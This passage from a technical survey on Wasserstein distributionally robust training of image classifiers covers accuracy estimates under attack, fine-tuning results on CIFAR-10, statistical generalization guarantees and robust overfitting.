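A 50-step attack on the test set took Bai and colleagues 1 to 12 hours on a single GPU. AutoAttack took 175 to 2,369 seconds per 100 images, depending on the network, or about 5 to 66 hours for all 10,000 (own calculation). Because these attacks are slow, Bai and colleagues derived an estimate that takes less than 1.5 seconds per 100 images.

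Let ℓ_c be the average loss on the images that the network classifies correctly and ℓ_w the average on the others. Suppose that an attack changes which images belong to each group but leaves both averages the same. Moving a share s of the images from the first group to the second then raises the overall loss by s(ℓ_w − ℓ_c). An adversary of radius ε can raise the overall loss by about εΥ, the premium from the first-order expansion, so the accuracy falls by at most about

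εΥ/(ℓ_w − ℓ_c).

The assumption about the averages is the weak point, since an attacker prefers the images that are easiest to misclassify. Suppose the network classifies every image correctly and has the same input gradient norm everywhere. Under the cut-off loss, any misclassified image has a loss of 0. Let half the images have a loss of −0.1 and the other half −0.9, so that the average gap to 0 is 0.5. If εΥ is 0.05, the estimated fall in accuracy is 0.05/0.5, or 10 per cent. But a W_2 adversary can move a quarter of the images by 2ε, which raises the loss of each by 0.1. If it picks images with a loss of −0.1, they all reach the boundary and accuracy falls by 25 per cent (own calculation).

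Bai and colleagues prove their bound only in the limit of small ε. They compared it with attack results for all 60 maximum-norm and all 20 Euclidean networks then in the ranking, and it worked well at small radii. For pointwise attacks at 8/255, however, the supposed lower bound on accuracy exceeded some networks' accuracy under AutoAttack, so it was not a true lower bound. The estimate is therefore useful for quick screening but does not certify robustness.

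### Fine-tuning against a shared budget

Bai and colleagues applied their 2025 fine-tuning method to five networks from the same ranking, for up to 20 epochs on 40,000 of the original CIFAR-10 training images. They used the other 10,000 to choose the best epoch. The table gives test accuracy in per cent before and after fine-tuning.

| Earlier training data | Clean | Pointwise attack | W_2 attack |
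|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, 100 epochs (the original TRADES network) | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 only, 115 epochs | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Additional external images, 400 epochs | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

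W_2 accuracy rose by between 1 and 10 points for all five networks, and clean accuracy fell for all five. Pointwise accuracy rose for the two networks trained only on CIFAR-10 and fell for the other three. Bai and colleagues summarise this as maintaining pointwise robustness, but that overstates the results for those three networks. They attribute the decline to fine-tuning on a small data set after training on a much larger one.

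Each row shows the best result from eight settings, which combine two step sizes, two ways of updating Υ, and training either the whole network or only its last layer. For the TRADES network, all four whole-network settings improved both kinds of robustness, while all four last-layer settings made both worse. The gain for the network with external images is much less reliable, because seven of its eight settings lowered W_2 accuracy and the reported increase of 1.15 points comes from the eighth.

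The table compares each network with its own starting point, not with the same network after 20 more epochs of pointwise training, so some of the improvement in the first two rows may come from additional training of any kind. The test attack also uses the same loss and number of steps as the training attack, so part of the gain may be specific to that attack.

The training attack is somewhat weaker, though, because it sets a separate budget for each minibatch. Before fine-tuning, the TRADES network had 64.0 per cent accuracy under this attack, compared with 57.6 per cent under the full W_2 attack and 70.6 per cent under the pointwise one. All three figures are well above the test results in the table, probably because they come from training images. For the two networks with synthetic data, the training attack was almost as strong as the full one.

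### Which results one can compare

The experiments have too little in common for a ranking of the methods.

| Study | Data | Inputs | Adversary in training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piat and colleagues | Avila | 8 | pointwise, maximum norm, up to 0.3 | 14 times PGD training |
| Sinha and colleagues | MNIST | 784 | fixed penalty, squared Euclidean cost | 5 to 10 times ordinary training |
| Bai and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | W_2 budget, maximum norm, 8/255 | up to 20 epochs on a trained network |

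A radius of 0.3 on Avila applies to normalised layout measurements, while a radius of 8/255 applies to pixel brightness. Only comparisons within a study hold the data and the attack constant, and these usually use PGD training as the baseline. The sampled method roughly matched PGD training on Avila, and the penalised method beat it on MNIST for small perturbations.

Wang and colleagues report that their φ-divergence method outperformed attack-based training in their tests when the perturbations were moderately large. They argue that the attacks used in such training rely on a linear approximation of the loss, which becomes less accurate further from the data. They also note that their method suits attacks that add something like white noise, so a test with random noise would favour it.

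The Avila results are no evidence that 150,000 samples per data point would be feasible for images. At the fastest attack speed that Bai and colleagues report, one GPU would take about 20 months per epoch to evaluate that many perturbations of each of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images (own calculation).

Xu and Zhu's Sinkhorn experiments on CIFAR-10 showed that training with far fewer samples is feasible. But the multilevel method drew at most 16 samples at once, and for the equal-slope linear loss, the best of 16 uniform samples reaches only about 2 per cent of the pointwise maximum (own calculation). The method's gains in robustness therefore probably come more from the Gaussian noise than from finding perturbations close to the worst case.

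## What does a low robust training loss promise about new data?

The accuracies in the previous section came from test sets, but Wasserstein training can also provide a guarantee without one. If the radius is large enough, the robust training loss (the distributional objective at the trained parameters) is an upper bound on the expected loss on new data.

### A ball large enough to contain the truth

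Let P be the unknown distribution from which the n training points are independent draws. If W_q(P, ρ0) ≤ ε, the adversary could choose P itself, so

E_P[L(θ, z)] ≤ robust training loss at θ.

This holds for every θ at once, so it remains true for parameters that training chose after seeing the sample.

The difficulty is how large the radius must be for the ball to contain P. Suppose that P is uniform on the unit cube, with distance measured in the maximum norm. By the earlier volume argument for candidate points, the average distance from a new point to the nearest training point is at least (m/(2m + 2))·n^(−1/m). Any plan that turns ρ0 into P must move mass at least that far on average. With n = 60,000, the radius must therefore be at least 0.11 for m = 8 and 0.492 for m = 784. With a hundred times as much data, these values fall to 0.063 and 0.490 (own calculation).

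A radius of 0.5 is useless for images because it lets the adversary turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no network can do better than guess the most common class. Real photographs fill only a small part of the cube, so they require a smaller radius, but it still depends on the dimension. Fournier and Guillin's theorem gives a sufficient radius with the same exponent, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used it to prove the first guarantees of this kind.

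### Why a much smaller radius can be enough

The inequality can hold even if P lies outside the ball. If the ball contained P, the inequality would hold for every loss function, but training uses only the losses L(θ, ·) for θ in some parameter set. For a well-behaved set with p parameters, the expected loss exceeds the ordinary training loss by a sampling gap of at most a constant times √(p/n). For small ε, the adversary raises the training loss by about εΥ, where Υ for q = 2 is the root mean square of the input gradient norms. If the sampling gap is at most 0.01 and Υ is at least 0.5, a radius of about 0.02 covers the gap, whatever m is (own calculation).

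The proofs work with the dual. Write b = ε^q for the transport budget, and let g be the amount by which the expected surrogate under P exceeds its average over the training points. Then

γb + (1/n) Σ_i φ_γ(θ, z_i) = γ(b − g/γ) + E_P[φ_γ(θ, z)].

Sampling error therefore effectively reduces the budget. If g/γ is at most some c for all relevant γ and θ, the robust training loss with budget b is at least the worst-case loss around P with budget b − c. This worst-case loss is at least E_P[L(θ, z)] when b ≥ c. The argument fails if γ can come close to zero, so both of the following papers first prove a lower bound on the best multiplier.

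### Smooth networks, then ReLU networks

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, prove that a W_2 radius of order 1/√n is enough for the robust training loss to bound the expected loss on new data with high probability. They require a compact, convex data space and losses that are twice differentiable in the data, with uniformly bounded and Lipschitz derivatives. The mean squared input gradient of the loss must also stay above a fixed positive number over the parameter set.

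Their theorem also covers shifted data. In their units, training with radius r protects against every distribution within √(r(r − r_n)) of P, where r_n is of order 1/√n. With r = 0.1 and r_n = 0.02, sampling error uses up about a tenth of the radius, leaving 0.089 for the shift (own calculation).

Networks with smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent qualify, but Azizian and colleagues leave non-smooth activations to future work. The theorem also doesn't cover the ELU networks of Sinha and colleagues and of Piat and colleagues, because the second derivative of an ELU jumps at zero. The gradient condition excludes any parameter set that contains the network with all weights zero (own calculation).

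*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) removes the smoothness conditions. The data space can be any compact metric space, and the transport cost can be any continuous function that is zero only when a point does not move. The loss need only be Lipschitz in the data and in the parameters, which must come from a compact set. This allows ReLU units and max-pooling. The guarantees still exclude parameter sets in which some choice of parameters makes the loss constant over the data.

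The greater generality weakens the rate for W_2. Le and Malick require a transport *budget* of order 1/√n, and for squared distance the budget is ε², so the radius is of order n^(−1/4). With 100 times as much data, the radius therefore shrinks by a factor of 3.2 instead of 10. The rates differ because Le and Malick use one fixed lower limit on the multiplier for all radii, while Azizian and colleagues show that this limit grows like 1/ε for small radii, which makes the budget cut c proportional to ε/√n.

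The constants matter more than the rate. Le and Malick's theorem sets a minimum sample size that depends on a measure of the parameter set's richness, which grows like √p for p parameters. If that measure is about √p times the largest loss, and losses are never negative, the theorem requires more than 80,000 training points per parameter. The 44,000-parameter network trained on Avila would need about 3.6 billion records (own calculation), but the training set has 10,430. Le and Malick suggest that the constants would improve if the analysis considered only the parameters that training is likely to select.

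Neither theorem covers an adversary that cannot change labels, as in most of the network experiments above. For classification, Le and Malick assign a finite transport cost to changing a label.

### Guarantees for the regularised objective

Both papers extend their results to entropic smoothing, which slightly changes the quantity being bounded. Azizian and colleagues set the temperature and the standard deviation of the reference noise proportional to the radius. The smoothed robust training loss then bounds the expected loss on new data with Gaussian noise added. This noisy loss can be lower than the expected loss on clean data if the data lie near peaks of the loss. With smoothing, they no longer need the condition on the input gradient.

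Le and Malick allow any reference noise. They put an entropy penalty in the objective and optionally a second one in the constraint. Their bound applies to the expected loss minus an entropy term, and the radius must exceed the transport cost of the noise. Their lower limit on the multiplier can be as small as exp(−L_max/τ), where L_max is the largest loss. With L_max = 2.3 and τ = 0.1, this is about 10^−10 (own calculation), and the required number of training points grows as the limit falls. The exponential that made sampling the perturbations so computationally demanding can therefore also increase the number of training points needed, even though these theorems assume that the average over perturbations is exact.

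### When the radius stands for an attack

So far the radius has served as an allowance for sampling error. If it instead stands for the strength of an attack, the relevant quantity is the worst-case loss around P, and the robust training loss only estimates it. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, bound the error of this estimate in both directions. For losses between 0 and β, the lowest achievable robust loss on the sample and the lowest achievable one around P differ in a given direction by at least 2D_n + s with probability at most

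exp(−2ns²/β²).

The term D_n measures how rich the parameter set is and falls as n grows. Neither term depends on the radius, whereas an earlier bound for fixed-radius Wasserstein training gets worse as the radius shrinks.

The theorem requires the loss to be Lipschitz in the input, but not smooth. It covers fixed labels, hard limits on each perturbation, and soft limits that penalise only the distance beyond a set radius, so it includes ordinary adversarial training, which has a pointwise objective. With β = 2.3 and n = 60,000, the random part s is only 0.011 at 95 per cent confidence. But if the richness of the set again grows like √p times β, 2D_n falls below β only with more than 576 training points per parameter (own calculation).

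Birrell and Shen also treat an adversary who reweights the training points before moving them, paying for both from one budget. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the price of reweighting, the dual is

min over γ > 0 of { γb + γ log( (1/n) Σ_i exp(φ_γ(θ, z_i)/γ) ) }.

The logarithm here averages over data points rather than perturbations, so computing each surrogate still requires searching for the worst perturbation. The guarantee applies to classification, and its failure probability includes an added term for the chance that some class is too rare in the sample.

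### An upper bound can be valid but high

A model that cannot fit the data may satisfy all these inequalities and still have a large loss. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the trained network's worst-case loss with the best that any sufficiently smooth function could achieve. Its networks have a constrained Lipschitz constant and may grow with n to approximate the target.

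With this stricter comparison, the input dimension m matters again. If the target has smoothness s, the excess worst-case loss shrinks like n^(−s/(2m+3s)), up to a logarithmic factor. For s = 1 and m = 8 the rate is n^(−1/19), so halving the bound takes about 524,000 times as much data. A sharper rate for least squares, n^(−2s/(2m+5s)), reduces that factor to about 1,400 (own calculation). Liu, Jiao and colleagues also prove the general rate for training with a fixed transport penalty.

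### Choosing the radius

None of these theorems gives a usable radius, because their constants depend on P and on the smallest multiplier over the whole parameter set, which nobody knows for a deep network. Azizian and colleagues, and also Le and Malick, describe finding a practical way to choose the radius as an open problem.

They do describe an upper limit on the radius, the *critical radius*. At this radius, for some θ in the parameter set, the adversary can move all of P to points where the loss is highest. The worst-case loss for that θ then equals the maximum loss and no longer depends on the data. Kuhn and colleagues note that if the radius shrinks to zero as the sample grows, the problem becomes ordinary training on the true distribution.

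For data from the same source, a simple alternative is to train with several radii and compare the networks on held-out data. With 10,000 held-out points and losses between 0 and 2.3, a network's expected loss is at most 0.028 above its held-out average, with 95 per cent confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. If one picks the best of ten radii on the same held-out set, the margin rises to 0.037. These margins do not depend on p or m (own calculation), so held-out data give a much tighter bound than the theorems about training loss.

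The same calculation works for the penalised certificate. If γ is fixed in advance, each held-out surrogate also lies between 0 and the largest loss, so γε² plus the average held-out surrogate plus 0.028 bounds the expected loss for every distribution within ε of P, with the same confidence (own calculation). But the surrogates must be exact or overestimated, and an inner search that misses the maximum underestimates them.

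### The extra term for a proxy

Apart from the pointwise case of Birrell and Shen, the guarantees concern an exact distributional or regularised worst case. A network trained with a proxy comes with a lower number. Since the sampled, smoothed and pointwise objectives all err downwards, a valid bound has the form

E_P[L(θ, z)] ≤ proxy value + (robust training loss − proxy value),

and someone has to bound the bracket from above. For the sampled objective, it contains the gap between the pointwise and distributional objectives, the smoothing error and the sampling error.

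The available bounds on these gaps are too loose to help. The gap between the pointwise and distributional objectives is at most Kε, but adding Kε to the ordinary training loss gives a valid bound that is at least as tight.

Another remedy is a larger radius. In the earlier example with uneven gradients, the pointwise adversary raised the loss 45 per cent as much as the W_2 adversary did, so it would need 2.2 times the radius to cover the same sampling gap. The best of 150,000 random perturbations of a 3,072-pixel image raised the loss only 2 per cent as much and would need about 50 times the radius (own calculation). These factors come from one example, and nobody knows the right factor for a trained network.

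Imperfect training of θ is a smaller problem. The upper bounds of Azizian and colleagues and of Le and Malick hold for every θ in the set, including a poor local minimum. Birrell and Shen also bound the gap between a trained network's worst-case loss around P and the lowest possible worst-case loss, with a term for optimisation error. If the proxy is never more than h below the robust training loss, a global minimiser of the proxy has an optimisation error of at most h (own calculation).

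### When robustness declines during training

Robust training often leads to *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls late in training, typically soon after the first reduction in the learning rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find it in both Wasserstein and PGD training. They attribute it largely to sampling error, which a radius chosen to match an attack does not account for.

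Their remedy gives the adversary a second budget. The ambiguity set contains every distribution ρ for which some intermediate distribution ρ′ satisfies

W_q(ρ0, ρ′) ≤ ε and KL(ρ′, ρ) ≤ κ.

The order of the arguments in the second condition matters because it lets the adversary add mass where ρ′ has none. Adding a share s counts as −log(1 − s) towards the limit κ. With κ = 0.1, the adversary can put 9.5 per cent of the mass on the worst input anywhere in the data space, with any label (own calculation).

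Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting robust training loss bounds the expected loss for all θ, except with probability at most

e^(−κn) (4/d)^C, with d = (ε/(D + 1))^q,

where D is the diameter of the data space and C the number of balls of radius d needed to cover it. To bound the loss under pointwise attacks of size ε on new data, the training radius must be slightly larger than ε. The theorem requires neither smoothness nor a limit on the number of parameters, and for fixed budgets the failure probability falls exponentially with n.

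But the proof again shows that the set contains P, so C grows exponentially with dimension. Liu, Wang and colleagues reply that images have a low intrinsic dimension, about 26 for CIFAR-10. Even so, covering a 26-dimensional unit cube would take at least 10^39 balls at ε = 8/255 and q = 1, and the bound would be informative only with about 10^41 images (own calculation).

Their algorithm approximates this adversary. For each minibatch, it uses a learned transport penalty to find perturbed images, then reweights them within the budget κ to raise the average loss. If a tenth of the images have a loss of 3 and the rest 0.5, κ = 0.1 raises the combined weight of the high-loss images from 10 to 28 per cent (own calculation). Unlike the adversary in the theorem, the reweighting step cannot add new images or wrong labels.

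They trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the best and final epochs measured under a ten-step PGD attack. The third method, by Bennouna and colleagues, also allows for sampling error but builds on ordinary adversarial training.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, final | CIFAR-100, best | CIFAR-100, final |
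|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.8 | 52.9 | 45.2 | 29.4 | 21.9 |
| Wasserstein | 83.9 | 53.2 | 46.6 | 29.4 | 22.1 |
| Bennouna and colleagues | 84.0 | 51.2 | 47.3 | 28.4 | 21.2 |
| Wasserstein with reweighting | 83.3 | 52.0 | 48.6 | 29.0 | 23.1 |

On CIFAR-10, reweighting reduces the decline under Wasserstein training from 6.6 to 3.4 points and gives the most robust final network. That network also does best under AutoAttack, with 44.1 per cent accuracy compared with 42.8 for plain Wasserstein training. The larger WideResNet-28-10 shows the same pattern.

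Stopping early works even better than reweighting. The best epoch of plain Wasserstein training reaches 53.2 per cent, higher than any epoch of the reweighted version. That figure is slightly too high because the epoch was selected by its test accuracy, but a validation set would probably find one nearly as good. Reweighting therefore helps mainly when training runs to the end. It also lowers clean accuracy, from 84.8 per cent at κ = 0 to 80.4 at κ = 0.2.
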